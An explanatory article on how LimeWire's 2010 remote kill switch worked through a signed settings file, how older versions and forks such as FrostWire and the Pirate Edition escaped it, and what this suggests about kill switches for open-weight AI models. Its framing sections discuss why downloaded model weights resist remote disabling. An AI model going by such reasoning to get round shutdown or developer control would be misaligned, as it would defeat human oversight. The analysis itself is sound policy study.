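# LimeWire's remote-disabling code, its forks, and whether kill switches can last in open-weight AI

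## What was LimeWire, and what does it mean to fork a program or switch it off remotely?

LimeWire was a free program for sharing files, mostly music, between personal computers over the internet. A New York company, Lime Wire LLC, released it in August 2000 and published its source code the following year, so that anyone could copy and change it. By 2010 people had downloaded it an estimated 200 million times, according to *LimeWire goes down, but where do its users go?* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). On 26 October 2010, a federal judge signed an order against the company, and the company responded with a signal that shut down copies of version 5.5.11 and later. LimeWire stopped working for most of its users that day.

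*Limewire Shut Down, Usage Swells in File-Sharing Alternatives*, a report in the law journal MTLR, pointed out that people with older versions of LimeWire could go on sharing files after the shutdown as long as they did not upgrade. So could people who used FrostWire, a modified version that other programmers had built from LimeWire's published code. The same company had written most of the code in all of these programs, but it could stop only some of them. Developers of AI models that anyone can download face a similar question about whether they could disable their own releases.

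### The program and the network

A client is the program a user installs to take part in a network. LimeWire was one of several clients for a network called Gnutella. Gribble (2010), a University of Washington computer scientist and Lime Wire's expert witness, emphasised this in *Declaration of Dr. Steven D. Gribble*. He compared LimeWire to Internet Explorer, saying that if Microsoft built a copyright filter into its browser, people using Firefox would never notice. The company was paying him and the comparison helped its case, but the record companies did not really contest the point. In June 2010 Lime Wire's lawyers, Sommer, Klausner and colleagues, objected in *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* that the company could not answer for FrostWire, MP3 Rocket and other programs it had never authorised. The record companies replied in *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' "Revised"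 Injunction* that they wanted Lime Wire only to filter what its own users exchanged with users of those programs, not to control the programs themselves.

AOL had already tried and failed to withdraw Gnutella. Two programmers at Nullsoft, a software firm that AOL had recently bought, put the first client online on 14 March 2000, and AOL took it down the next day. By then thousands of people had a copy, and within days other programmers had worked out the protocol (the format of the messages that clients exchange) and started writing compatible clients.

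The network has no central computer. A freshly installed client starts with a list of addresses that may be online, some of which ship with the program, and connects to a handful of them. When the user types in a search, the client sends it to those neighbours. Each neighbour checks its own shared files and forwards the search to its neighbours, and this continues for a fixed number of steps. In the early protocol a client kept about five connections and a search could travel seven steps. If no two paths ever crossed, one search would reach

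5 × (1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶) = 27,305 computers.

Paths often crossed, so the real number was lower. Later versions of the protocol left the forwarding to better-connected machines and cut the limit to four steps. In both designs, once a search found a match, the file traveled directly from the computer that had it to the one that requested it. Kimba Wood, the judge in the case, noted in *Opinion & Order* (2010) that LimeWire's default settings offered everything a user downloaded to other users, so each download could add another source for the same song.

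Napster, the best-known music-sharing service before LimeWire, ran its searches through the company's own computers, so a court order against one company was enough to end the service for everybody. Gnutella had no equivalent machine. If Lime Wire had turned off every server it owned, the installed copies would have lost their updates and the company's spam blocking but kept finding one another. The company told the court in July 2008 that if it went out of business, "users could continue using LimeWire without interruption," as quoted by Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog at Princeton University.

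An order that only closed the company's website and servers would therefore not have affected existing users. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010), the order that Wood signed in October 2010 also required Lime Wire to disable file trading for "legacy" users, meaning people who already had the program. To comply, the company had to change what the program did on users' own computers.

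### Source code, the GPL and the name

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and edit, and then convert it into a form that a computer can run. Many companies keep their source code private, but Lime Wire published its code under the GNU General Public License (GPL). This licence lets anyone run, study and change the program, and pass on original or modified copies. The main condition is that anyone who distributes the program must make the source code available and offer their version under the same terms. People who change a copy only for their own use don't have to share it. The licence has no clause that lets the author take these rights back from people who follow its terms.

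A fork is a separate version of a program that other people make from the published source code and maintain themselves. Forking LimeWire to remove its shutdown feature was fairly routine work. An outside programmer could download the source, find and delete the lines that acted on the shutdown signal, rebuild the program and post the result. Another option was to start from source code older than the feature. FrostWire's programmers had split off in 2004, long before the feature existed.

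The GPL licenses a program's code but not its name. Copyright protects the code, while trademark law protects the name and logo that tell customers whose product they have. Even if a fork matched LimeWire line for line apart from the shutdown check, its makers would need the company's permission to call it LimeWire. This matters because most people find a program by its name. *Limewire Must Close After Four-Year Court Fight* (eWeek, 2010) describes a large legal notice that covered the landing page of LimeWire's website after the order. The notice would not have directed visitors to a fork. Two Austrian brothers have since bought the brand, and in 2022 they used it for a digital collectibles marketplace unrelated to the old program.

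### What a kill switch needs

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone other than the user stop software, or an AI model, from running. When the software sits on the user's own computer, a kill switch has three parts:

- code in the installed copy that obeys a signal;
- a channel that carries the signal to that copy;
- a party able to send it.

Lime Wire LLC added code to LimeWire in version 5.5.11 that let the company disable the program remotely. It could send the command through simpp.xml, a signed file of settings that LimeWire clients applied.

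If any one of these is missing, the switch does nothing. Copies of version 5.5.10 displayed a message about the court order at startup but kept sharing files, because they contained no code to stop them. A fork could remove the disabling code, ignore the company's settings file, or both. The remote-disabling code would also have sat unused in millions of copies if Lime Wire had closed in September 2010 without sending anything.

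Adding a kill switch to an ordinary program can take only a small change. Freedom to Tinker observes that many modern programs already contact their maker to check for a new version, though very few refuse to run until the user installs it. A program that checks for updates already has a way to receive messages from its maker. Lime Wire had been using its settings file for years to block spammers and announce new versions, so it only had to add code that would disable the program on a signal sent through that file.

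### The lawsuit in dates

- June 2000: Mark Gorton founds Lime Wire, which releases its program in August.
- 4 August 2006: record companies sue in the federal court in Manhattan.
- 11 May 2010: Judge Wood rules that Lime Wire, its parent company and Gorton induced copyright infringement.
- 4 June 2010: the record companies propose a permanent injunction, a lasting court order against the business.
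- 25 July 2010: Lime Wire releases version 5.5.11, with the remote-disabling code.
- 26 October 2010: Wood signs an injunction whose terms both sides have accepted, and Lime Wire shuts off most of its users.
- 3 May 2011: a jury trial over damages begins.
- 12 May 2011: the two sides settle for $105 million.

Thirteen record companies won the May 2010 ruling, as their lawyers announced in Cravath's *Summary Judgment Victory for Major Record Companies* (2010). Lime Wire lost on the ground of inducement, which means distributing a product with the aim of getting people to infringe copyright with it. A statistician working for the record companies took a random sample of 1,800 files on LimeWire and found that 93% were protected by copyright, or very probably were. He put the figure at 98.8% for files that users tried to download. The defence objected to the record companies' help in collecting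 and sorting the sample, but Wood found his method sound and noted that Lime Wire had offered no study of its own.

The judgment bound Lime Wire and the people behind it, but it did not outlaw the code. Wood decided the inducement claim on what the company had intended. According to Freedom to Tinker, the court largely avoided the questions of whether Gnutella had lawful uses and whether a person could legally distribute a client for it. To stop an unrelated programmer's fork, a record company would have had to go back to court.

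Justia's *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, a copy of the court's docket, lists settlement conferences during the damages phase on 3, 9 and 11 May 2011, and the case settled the next day. Without a settlement, Gorton could have faced liability of up to $1.4 billion, according to JURIST's *Record companies reach settlement with file-sharing site LimeWire*. Most copies of LimeWire had stopped working more than six months before the settlement.

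Lime Wire released version 5.5.11, which contained the remote-disabling code, three months before the agreed injunction and nine months before the damages trial. Some talk of damages may well have been under way by then. The two sides had been negotiating for months before October, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the record companies wanted their damages claims settled before they would agree to license a new LimeWire music service.

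The timing still looks awkward for Lime Wire. In June 2010 its lawyers told the court that the company could not disable copies already installed, which the record companies disputed in *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' "Revised" Injunction*. About five weeks later it released a version that it could disable. Freedom to Tinker infers that Lime Wire already knew a court would make it shut down. That is plausible, since the record companies' proposed order would have required this. But Lime Wire was also telling the court that it planned a new version with a better copyright filter. Code that stops an old copy until the user upgrades would have helped with that plan too, so the release date fits either explanation.

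### Weights, hosted models and inference

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that its developer arrives at through training. Running the trained model to produce an output is called inference. The provider of a hosted model runs inference on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet without receiving the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run inference on their own machine.

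A hosted model is roughly like Napster. The provider can stop it for everyone by turning off its own machines, and a court with power over the provider can order it to. An open-weight model is more like LimeWire after installation, because the copies sit on computers that the developer does not control, and their owners can alter and share them. Any kill switch in an open-weight model has to work for users who can remove it. LimeWire is worth studying because its developer, Lime Wire, tried a kill switch on a very large number of users and the results are public.

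If anything, disabling a model remotely is harder for an AI developer than disabling LimeWire was for its maker. LimeWire was a program, so its maker could add a few lines that checked for a signal. A file of weights is a table of numbers that the user runs with a separate program of their choice. Ordinary weights contain nothing that checks for a signal and no channel to receive one. LimeWire also had to be online to be useful, which let the company send it a settings file, whereas a downloaded model can answer questions on a computer that is offline.

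## How did LimeWire's remote-disabling code work, and when was it added?

Lime Wire shut down its clients through a settings file named simpp.xml. The fullest public description comes from Mitch Golden, who explained the file in 2009 in Freedom to Tinker's *A Freedom-of-Speech-based Approach To Limiting Filesharing* and came back to it after the shutdown in Freedom to Tinker's *The End of Gnutella?*. Taken together, his posts give this sequence for 26 October 2010:

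1. Lime Wire issued a last version of simpp.xml, signed with a cryptographic key that only the company held.
2. Clients that received the file checked the signature, found it valid and applied the settings.
3. One setting announced that a new version of LimeWire was available.
4. Clients of version 5.5.11 or later closed, and would not run again until the user installed the new version.
5. Lime Wire never released one.

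Only the forced closure was new that year. Users of earlier versions could ignore an upgrade notice and keep using the program, but version 5.5.11 made the upgrade compulsory. Lime Wire announced an upgrade that nobody could get, which made a seemingly temporary stop permanent.

Golden writes that this shut off most LimeWire users, though he gives no figures. If he is right, most users had moved to version 5.5.11 or later within three months of its release, many of them probably because of an ordinary upgrade notice.

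### The upgrade that nobody could install

Golden's statement that the company released no new version probably means that users could install nothing to get the program working again. Some version histories do list a LimeWire 5.5.16 dated 26 October 2010, but it comes after 5.5.11, so it would have contained the disabling code itself. Golden reports that from that day, the only thing anyone could download from LimeWire's website was a PDF of the injunction. According to Loeb & Loeb, the injunction also barred Lime Wire from offering a new version without the record companies' permission, so a working replacement issued that day would have broken an order the company had just accepted.

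Version 5.5.16 was most likely the last ordinary release. The listed date could be either the day it came out (shortly before the order took effect) or the day Lime Wire withdrew the software. Either way, the release did not help anyone whose client had closed.

These clients received only a changed setting. The code that acted on it was already on the computer, because the user had installed it with version 5.5.11 or later. People also disagree about what to call this mechanism, but "auto-update" is wrong because an automatic updater downloads and installs new code.

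"Backdoor" is closer, but Golden's term, "kill switch", is better. A backdoor usually means a hidden way into a computer that bypasses its owner's permission, and few LimeWire users can have known that the company could close their program. But LimeWire was open-source, so a programmer could find the feature by reading the code, and Golden does not suggest that the upgrade notice could do anything beyond closing the program.

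### Why nobody else could send or cancel the signal

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The company keeps the private key secret and signs with it. The public key can only check signatures, so the company can safely put it inside every copy of the program. To sign a file, the company uses a formula to reduce it to a short number called a hash, then signs the hash. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

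RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the idea with toy numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, let the private key be 7, and suppose that the file's hash is 4. To sign, the company raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

To check the signature, a client raises it to the power of 3 and divides by 33 again:

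16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the hash, 4.

If someone edits the file to remove the upgrade announcement and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the client rejects the file. The editor would need the private key to produce a signature that gives 5. Anyone could work out the key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

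So, as Golden put it, "no one else may send the list." Neither a record company nor a prankster could shut the clients down alone, and a sympathetic programmer could not call off the shutdown by sending everyone a corrected file. Someone might still have been able to resend an older file that Lime Wire had signed. The usual defence is to put a serial number inside the signed text and have clients ignore any file older than the one they already have.

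Only Lime Wire could send the signal, so the court needed the company's help. The signature protected only the message, so a fork could still ignore the file.

### What else the file controlled

The best-known setting in simpp.xml was a list of internet addresses that LimeWire clients refused to connect to. Lime Wire used it against firms such as MediaDefender, which put fake copies of songs on Gnutella so that people searching for the real ones would get junk. Golden describes the method as blocking every address that belongs to the firm's internet provider, and says Lime Wire could remove a firm from the network within hours. This could also cut off the provider's other customers. Golden thought the company would happily lose 1% of its users if that kept the fakes out.

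Other file-sharing programs also had block lists, but their users generally chose the source and could open and edit the list. LimeWire users had no choice of list, though they could turn the blocking off in an advanced settings panel. Golden thought a typical user would not know about it.

Reading the file, he also found that Lime Wire's server could contact a running client and request information about what it was doing. He compared this to "mini-spyware", but admitted he did not know what the company did with the information. Lime Wire added more of these inspection features before it added the kill switch, and they are arguably closer to a "backdoor" than the kill switch is.

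The lawsuit also revealed that Lime Wire had some remote control over LimeWire's optional copyright filter, which compared files with a list of known infringing ones. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Permanent Injunction* (Pomerantz, Klaus and Blavin, 2010), written by the record companies' lawyers, cites a passage about the filter in Judge Wood's May 2010 ruling. Lime Wire could turn the filter off in every installed copy by sending out a setting, but had designed the system so that it could not turn the filter on remotely.

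The final simpp.xml contained an empty block list, which let every banned address back onto the network, for older clients as well as the ones that closed. Spam soon returned. LimeWire Pirate Edition, an unofficial version, appeared soon afterwards. In Complete Music Update's *Unofficial new version of LimeWire appears online*, an anonymous source connected with it says that LimeWire's last developers had to shut down the company's servers and change the remote settings "to try to harm the Gnutella network".

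That supports Golden on the main fact, that Lime Wire did this through remote settings. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the source was promoting a rival version and does not explain who wanted the harm. Maintaining a block list was a service to LimeWire's users, and the record companies had asked the court to end Lime Wire's support for installed copies. Lime Wire may have emptied the list just to stop providing that service. But it could have stopped by leaving the last list in place, so the accusation is hard to dismiss.

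### What the injunction required

The record companies had asked for a shutdown of installed copies in public, months before it happened. On 4 June 2010 their lawyer Kelly Klaus filed the text that they wanted Wood to sign, *[Proposed] Permanent Injunction Against Lime Wire LLC* (2010). It used the name "Legacy Software" for the copies that people already had. Lime Wire would have to "use all technologically possible means" to stop the users of those copies infringing. The draft gave examples:

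- disabling searching, downloading, uploading and file trading in the old copies, or disabling the copies altogether;
- changing the default settings to block the sharing of unauthorised media files;
- giving all users a tool to uninstall the program;
- adding a copyright filter, in a new version if necessary.

Lime Wire would need approval from the record companies and the court before it distributed a new version. If it got that approval, it would have to use all reasonable lawful means to persuade or "compel" people to upgrade.

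The order that Wood signed in October kept much of this. InformationWeek's *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down* quotes the 17-page document as requiring the company to disable the "searching, downloading, uploading, file trading, and/or file distribution functionality" of its software, which repeats the June draft almost word for word. Golden also quotes a requirement to disable "all functionality of the Legacy Software", which matches the draft too. According to Loeb & Loeb, the final terms included the uninstall tool and the record companies' control over new versions. Their summary says Lime Wire was to "encourage" people to upgrade, where the draft said "compel", but summaries often soften wording, so this may not have been a real concession.

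The order took effect immediately, as Associated Press (2010) reported, and Lime Wire had 14 days to file a progress report. Lime Wire was separately required to provide an uninstall tool because closing a program does not remove it from a computer.

In the opposition brief held by Justia, Lime Wire's lawyers had argued that the phrase "all technologically possible means" was too vague for a court order, because a company facing penalties for contempt has to be able to tell exactly what it must do. But the phrase also protected the company, because the draft did not require Lime Wire to disable copies if it truly had no way to do so. Once the company released version 5.5.11, it could no longer use that defence for anyone who installed that version.

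Pomerantz and colleagues quote a LimeWire engineer as explaining that the design team resisted central control over the client because of the "potential for court-ordered or injunction cases". The team worried that a court would force the company to use any such control on behalf of copyright holders, which is more or less what a court did in October 2010.

### What Lime Wire told the court

In its motion for summary judgment of 18 July 2008, Lime Wire said it had "no ability to alter, disable, or upgrade LimeWire remotely" once a user had installed the program. Golden quotes this statement and contrasts it with what the company did in 2010.

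Lime Wire's statement seems to have been true about disabling when the company made it, since the code that closed the client first appeared two years and a week later, on 25 July 2010. The claim about upgrading also holds up, because even in October 2010 the user would have had to install the new version. The claim about altering was a stretch, because the company was already sending block lists to installed copies and could switch off their filters. Its lawyers might have answered that changing a setting does not alter the program, but a judge who read the statement would not have guessed how much Lime Wire could do with settings.

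The company said much the same in June 2010, in answer to the proposed injunction. According to the record companies' table of both sides' positions, now on Justia, Lime Wire said that it could not disable installed copies, change their default settings, or send a message to every user who connected. The record companies replied that the company's own expert, Gribble, had testified otherwise, and that Gorton had told a congressional committee that LimeWire could block the sharing of certain file types by default.

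Lime Wire denied that it could *disable* old copies, and the record companies answered that it could *affect* them, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Both statements may have been accurate in June. In his new declaration that month, Gribble was careful to call the company powerless over other programs but not over its own. He also sketched a filter in which each LimeWire client would check a song against a central list and block the transfer if it matched. He stressed that such designs were hypothetical, and this one would have needed new code in the client.

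Lime Wire's claim about messages was weaker, because it was already using simpp.xml to announce new versions to running clients. In October, copies too old to be disabled remotely did display a notice about the court order.

The 2008 statement about disabling need not have been a lie, because the software changed afterwards. The June 2010 statement is more troubling because version 5.5.11 followed it so closely. If programmers were already working on the disabling feature, the company told the court accurately that it lacked the ability, but left out something the judge would have wanted to know. If they started only afterwards, the company had nothing to disclose.

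### Did Lime Wire add the code because of the injunction?

The settlement that JURIST reported came more than nine months after version 5.5.11, which casts doubt on one account that Lime Wire inserted the code while it was settling the case.

Lime Wire released the code while the record companies' request for an injunction was pending. The companies filed the request on 4 June and replied to Lime Wire's objections on 28 June in Pomerantz, Klaus, LeMoine and colleagues' *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2010). Version 5.5.11 followed four weeks later. It is less certain whether the two sides were negotiating the terms by then. They agreed on an order in October after months of talks, but in June Lime Wire was still asking Judge Wood to refuse any injunction. It had also filed two motions asking her to reconsider the ruling against it, which would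 have removed the basis for an injunction if she had granted them.

Golden's inference that Lime Wire already knew it would have to shut down rests only on the release date. No known court record or developer statement confirms it. The anonymous Pirate Edition source described what developers did in October, but not why the code was added in July. There may be more evidence to find, because some of the relevant argument was not public. The June reply brief was under seal until 29 November 2010, a month after the shutdown, and the public version of Lime Wire's opposition appears to leave out its argument about installed copies.

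Golden doesn't clearly distinguish between knowing that a shutdown was possible and knowing that Wood would grant one. Lime Wire could have learned only the first from the record companies' draft order.

The design of the code gives some support to the other explanation, that Lime Wire wanted to move users to a version with a better copyright filter. The code tied the shutdown to a new version, which was unnecessary if the only aim was to end the program. The planned acoustic filter would recognise songs by their sound, and Lime Wire asked to go on distributing the existing software until the filter was ready. Its lawyers also cited a judge in an earlier file-sharing case, *Grokster*, who had worried that an immediate ban on distribution might make it harder to move users to a filtered version later. The record companies' own draft would have required Lime Wire to make users upgrade if the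 court approved a new version.

Lime Wire also had a commercial reason. On the day of the shutdown, its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the company was far along with a new music service, including a desktop player and a catalogue of songs to stream or download. If the record companies had licensed their music to the service, the same forced upgrade could have turned millions of file sharers into potential customers. But Lime Wire had no launch date, and it is not clear whether it had signed any deals with the record companies.

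None of this rules out Golden's reading. Whatever the programmers intended, the simplest way to build a shutdown into LimeWire was to attach it to the upgrade notice that clients already received. The company may also have wanted a feature that would be useful whether it won or lost, which seems the most likely explanation because it could not know the outcome in July 2010.

The best evidence would be a log of changes to LimeWire's source code, showing who added the remote-disabling code and when. A release date gives only the latest day someone could have written it. The record companies filed their motion for an injunction on 4 June, so if the work began before then, the proposed injunction cannot have prompted it. Lime Wire kept its source code on a website open to all developers, and in the motion the record companies asked the court to make Lime Wire take it offline.

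## Why did versions without the code survive, and what did they lose?

Official copies of LimeWire up to version 5.5.10 lacked the remote-disabling code, so Lime Wire's signal could not close them. FrostWire, an older fork, also kept working. In November 2010, anonymous programmers released a new fork, LimeWire Pirate Edition, that ignored the company's settings. All of these versions outlasted LimeWire's own service, but spam soon made the Gnutella network much less useful, and FrostWire left it in 2011.

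### Official versions up to 5.5.10

Lime Wire itself wrote these versions, and people who had put off upgrading since July 2010 could keep using them without modifying anything. The anonymous Pirate Edition source quoted in Complete Music Update called 5.5.10 the "last functioning version" of LimeWire.

Keeping an old copy had drawbacks. According to the same source, Lime Wire laid off its remaining developers after the shutdown, so the company would not fix any more faults or security holes. Anyone who changed computers had to find an installer somewhere other than LimeWire's website. The old copies also still applied simpp.xml, so they lost their block list just as the other copies did.

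### FrostWire

FrostWire grew out of a dispute about filtering. In 2005 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, threatened to sue Lime Wire unless it stopped its users from offering copyrighted songs. According to Neowin, a technology news site, the company responded with a filter that stopped users from sharing any audio file that lacked one of two kinds of licence. Programmers in LimeWire's open-source community used the published code to make FrostWire, a client without a filter. Other accounts say that Lime Wire only considered the blocking code, and that the copyright filter that came up later in the lawsuit was optional.

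FrostWire probably dates from 2005, although many accounts give 2004, including *FrostWire ‘Kills’ Gnutella to Go All BitTorrent*, a report from the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak. The project's own description on Launchpad, which hosts open-source software, says that LimeWire developers announced the fork in late 2005, and Neowin gives September of that year. The motive also fits 2005. The RIAA sent its threats after the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster that June, and in 2004 nobody had yet proposed the filter that led the programmers to leave.

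FrostWire was nearly identical to LimeWire at first, and the company Lime Wire may have had some remote control over it too. On *Talk:FrostWire*, the discussion page for Wikipedia's FrostWire article, one user wrote in August 2007 that FrostWire had offered an update that turned out to be LimeWire. In October 2008 another user found that the update link in version 4.17 still led to LimeWire's site. A commenter suggested that FrostWire's developers were merging in new LimeWire code without checking all of it. If so, Lime Wire might have had as much control over FrostWire as over its own program.

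Nobody in the discussion confirmed this. Whatever control Lime Wire had in 2007, FrostWire did not shut down in October 2010, and TorrentFreak reports that it became the leading Gnutella client. FrostWire's version numbers still began with 4, so its developers may not have copied much from LimeWire 5, where the company added the disabling code. The version numbers alone don't prove that. Developers of a fork that regularly copies code from the original have to check what they merge, because they can add a kill switch by accident.

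### LimeWire Pirate Edition and WireShare

On 8 November 2010, someone using the name MetaPirate released LimeWire Pirate Edition, according to HITB's *RIAA Believes Current or Former Lime Wire Employee Launched Pirate Edition* (2010). Its makers told reporters that they had:

- removed everything that depended on Lime Wire's servers;
- disabled all remote settings;
- taken out the advertising and a bundled browser toolbar;
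- switched on the features of LimeWire Pro, the paid version, for free.

Disabling the remote settings cut the channel that a kill switch needs.

The RIAA suspected a current or former Lime Wire employee. MetaPirate denied any connection with the company, and MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* reports that the RIAA got permission to seek MetaPirate's identity and company documents about past and present staff. The makers seemed to know what Lime Wire's developers had done on their last day. But the source code was public, so an outsider could have made every change on the list.

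The Pirate Edition became WireShare, a name the project was using by March 2015. SourceForge's *WireShare*, the project's download page, describes it as the Pirate Edition under a new name and says that its developers work without pay. Some listings date WireShare's release to 28 October 2010, two days after the shutdown, which makes it look like a separate, earlier project. That date may refer to an early build, but the public release came in November.

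### Did the 5.6 beta contain the disabling code?

The download site TechSpot lists the Pirate Edition as "based on the latest beta, LimeWire 5.6", so MetaPirate's team started from a test release rather than version 5.5.10. The version numbers do not show whether that beta came before or after 5.5.11, the first version with the disabling code, because companies often test a future version while still updating the current one.

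The TorrentFreak excerpt that opens the Slashdot discussion *LimeWire Lives Again* (2010) has a better clue. According to the excerpt, Lime Wire released the beta briefly in 2010 and withdrew it when the company lost its lawsuit. If that means the May ruling on liability, Lime Wire withdrew the beta more than two months before it released 5.5.11. In that case, the beta probably did not contain the code, unless the developers were testing the code well before they released it.

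That reading is plausible because TorrentFreak (2010) had already covered the May ruling that found the company liable. But other news sites used "lost" for the October injunction. HITB, for instance, wrote that the RIAA won its case at the end of October. A beta that Lime Wire withdrew in October could easily have come after 5.5.11 and contained the same code.

The beta probably never contained the disabling code, but this depends on how one phrase in a news story is read. A programmer could settle the question by comparing the beta's source code with version 5.5.11's. LimeWire's GPL code is still public on GitHub at *wiregit/wirecode*, though finding the right version might take some work. The answer made little difference to people who used the Pirate Edition, because the code needed a signal from Lime Wire and the edition's makers had stopped the program from accepting one.

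### Why Lime Wire could not stop them

The old official copies survived because they were on computers that Lime Wire did not control, and because Gnutella accepted any client that used its protocol. If every client had needed to log in to a Lime Wire server, the company could have shut out the old copies and FrostWire on the same day, whatever code they contained.

A new fork also needed source code and permission to change it, and Lime Wire had provided both by publishing LimeWire under the GPL. Programmers had been copying the source for years, so taking down the company's code website would not have removed it from circulation. The Pirate Edition was one result, and another clone, LuckyWire, had its source on a public Google site. In March 2011, flan_suse (2011), in *[Request] luckywire* asked users of the Arch Linux operating system to package LuckyWire.

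If LimeWire had been closed-source, the old copies would probably have survived just as well, since their users never used the source code. The Pirate Edition seems less likely, because its makers would have had to reverse-engineer the compiled program to find the remote settings, and distributing the result would have infringed Lime Wire's copyright.

### The order against the Pirate Edition's website

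Lime Wire quickly disowned the Pirate Edition. It posted a notice telling the makers to stop using its software, name and trademark. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, thought the company was mainly trying to avoid blame in court. That seems likely, because the October order restricted the company's own distribution of the program, the damages trial was still to come, and the record companies already suspected Lime Wire's staff.

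A court then ordered MetaPirate's website to close. MTLR says that Lime Wire obtained the order, though some coverage at the time blamed the RIAA. MetaPirate did not contest the order. People kept sharing the program through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so closing the website removed the official download page but not the copies.

The order did not establish that forking LimeWire was illegal, because nobody argued that it was legal. The LimeWire name was an obvious legal weakness, because the GPL did not cover it. WireShare's developers say they changed the name "for legal reasons". They don't specify the reasons, but trademark is the most likely one. The new name made the project easier to defend legally but harder for former LimeWire users to find.

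### The FTC's case against FrostWire

FrostWire's main legal trouble was over users' privacy, not music piracy. In October 2011 its publisher, FrostWire LLC, agreed to settle consumer protection charges from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that FrostWire's Android app was set up to share users' photos, videos and documents publicly as soon as they installed it. It also alleged that some desktop versions misled users into thinking that files they had downloaded from Gnutella would stay private.

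FrostWire and its head, Angel Leon, did not admit the charges, and no court ruled on them. The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2011) let FrostWire keep publishing file-sharing software but required it to explain clearly what the software shared and to let users choose. It also barred FrostWire from distributing desktop versions from before 10 June 2011 or Android versions from before 6 May.

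The order also covered copies that people already had. Within ten business days, FrostWire had to send them an update that turned off the disputed sharing, with a prominent notice and a button to install it. Users could ignore the notice and keep running the old program. A year earlier, the order against Lime Wire had required the company to disable its old copies. The FTC wanted people to stop sharing files by mistake, and an optional update was enough for that.

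This part of the settlement implies that by 2011 FrostWire could send messages to its installed copies, much as Lime Wire could. People who moved to FrostWire had escaped Lime Wire's kill switch, but they now relied on FrostWire's developers not to build one.

### How spam came back

Any computer could join Gnutella, which left the network open to spam as well as forks. A spammer's computer could answer any search by claiming to have the file. *A Freedom-of-Speech Approach To Limiting Filesharing* (Golden, 2009) sorts the fakes into ordinary commercial spam, pornography and advertisements for it, viruses, and "spoof files", the decoys that MediaDefender and similar firms put out for record labels.

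Lime Wire's block list had kept this under some control. On Freedom to Tinker in 2009, Golden called the list the only part of Gnutella still centralised and predicted that the network would become useless for downloading infringing music if LimeWire were shut down. It was a good prediction. By February 2011 a Wikipedia editor was adding a section on flooding to the FrostWire article, and that summer FrostWire's developers gave up on the network.

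By June 2011, some users could already see how hard the spam would be to block. In *Spammers Win*, a thread on the forum of Shareaza, another file-sharing client, skinvista (2011) reported that less than an hour of searches had turned up a thousand addresses that behaved in the same coordinated way. Many were in ranges that internet providers assign to homes, so Lime Wire's old method of blocking whole providers would also have blocked a lot of ordinary users.

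### Why FrostWire left Gnutella

FrostWire had supported BitTorrent since 2006, alongside Gnutella. In June 2011 its team announced that version 5 would drop Gnutella. They told TorrentFreak that they wanted to build the best BitTorrent client they could instead of "fighting the endless spam battle". They also said they were "no longer interested in or capable of developing" the Gnutella protocol.

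Golden argued on Freedom to Tinker in 2011 that Lime Wire could police the network because it earned enough from advertising and its paid version. In Golden's account, FrostWire had neither, so when Lime Wire stopped, nobody with comparable resources took over. FrostWire may have had slightly more income than this suggests, though probably still far less than Lime Wire. Commenters on Wikipedia reported that its installer came with the Ask toolbar in 2008 and a Bing toolbar in 2010, and companies usually pay for such bundling.

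People in the Shareaza thread had other explanations. One said that spam had made Gnutella useless to him long before the shutdown. This is weaker evidence against Golden than it seems, because LimeWire's block list went only to LimeWire users and he was posting on a Shareaza forum. Stronger evidence comes from a commenter on FrostWire's Wikipedia page, who remembered the same flood of fakes from his years using LimeWire itself. The block list therefore can't have worked perfectly even before the shutdown.

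Another user in the thread, aaron_walkhouse, thought FrostWire had given up too soon. He said he had cleaned up his own search results in a week with a small address filter and a small keyword filter, and he published instructions for FrostWire 4.21.8. If he was right, spam control did not need a company's budget. But his filters had been running for only a short time, and other people had to install them by hand. Lime Wire updated its list for everyone automatically and could respond when spammers moved. One volunteer probably could not have kept that up for the whole network.

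The loss of users would also have raised the proportion of spam in search results, even if the amount of spam had stayed the same. Suppose a search used to return 90 real files and 10 fakes. If nine in ten of the people sharing real files leave, the same search returns 9 real files and 10 fakes, and the proportion of fakes rises from 10% to 53%. These numbers are invented, but one participant in the thread estimated that 80–90% of Gnutella's users had left by October 2011, and a Shareaza programmer said more than 60% of his results were usually spam.

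FrostWire may also have had a legal reason to leave Gnutella. The FTC's complaint about the desktop program concerned files that people had downloaded from that network. The settlement treated versions from before 10 June 2011 as the faulty ones, so FrostWire and the FTC were probably already in contact when FrostWire announced its departure on 27 June. Leaving would have removed part of the problem. But FrostWire could also have fixed its sharing settings and stayed, and its developers did not mention the FTC when they explained the decision.

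Golden is probably right that losing Lime Wire's spam control did serious damage. He gives less weight to Gnutella's loss of most of its users at the same time, which would have raised the share of fakes and left FrostWire's developers with less reason to fight them. The team could easily switch to BitTorrent, since FrostWire already supported it and had replaced its BitTorrent engine in February 2010. Without that option, they might have tried something like aaron_walkhouse's filters first.

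FrostWire also lost some of Gnutella's independence when it moved to BitTorrent. FrostWire 5 took its search results from websites such as isoHunt and BTJunkie. Golden pointed out that this was closer to Napster's design than to Gnutella's, because a central site did the searching. Copyright owners could go after those sites one at a time, although he expected new ones to keep replacing them.

### What is still maintained in late 2026

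FrostWire is still being developed. Its team released version 7.1.2 for Windows, macOS and Linux on 26 October 2026, sixteen years after LimeWire's shutdown. The latest Android version dates from December 2024. FrostWire is still open-source, but it has not used Gnutella since version 5.

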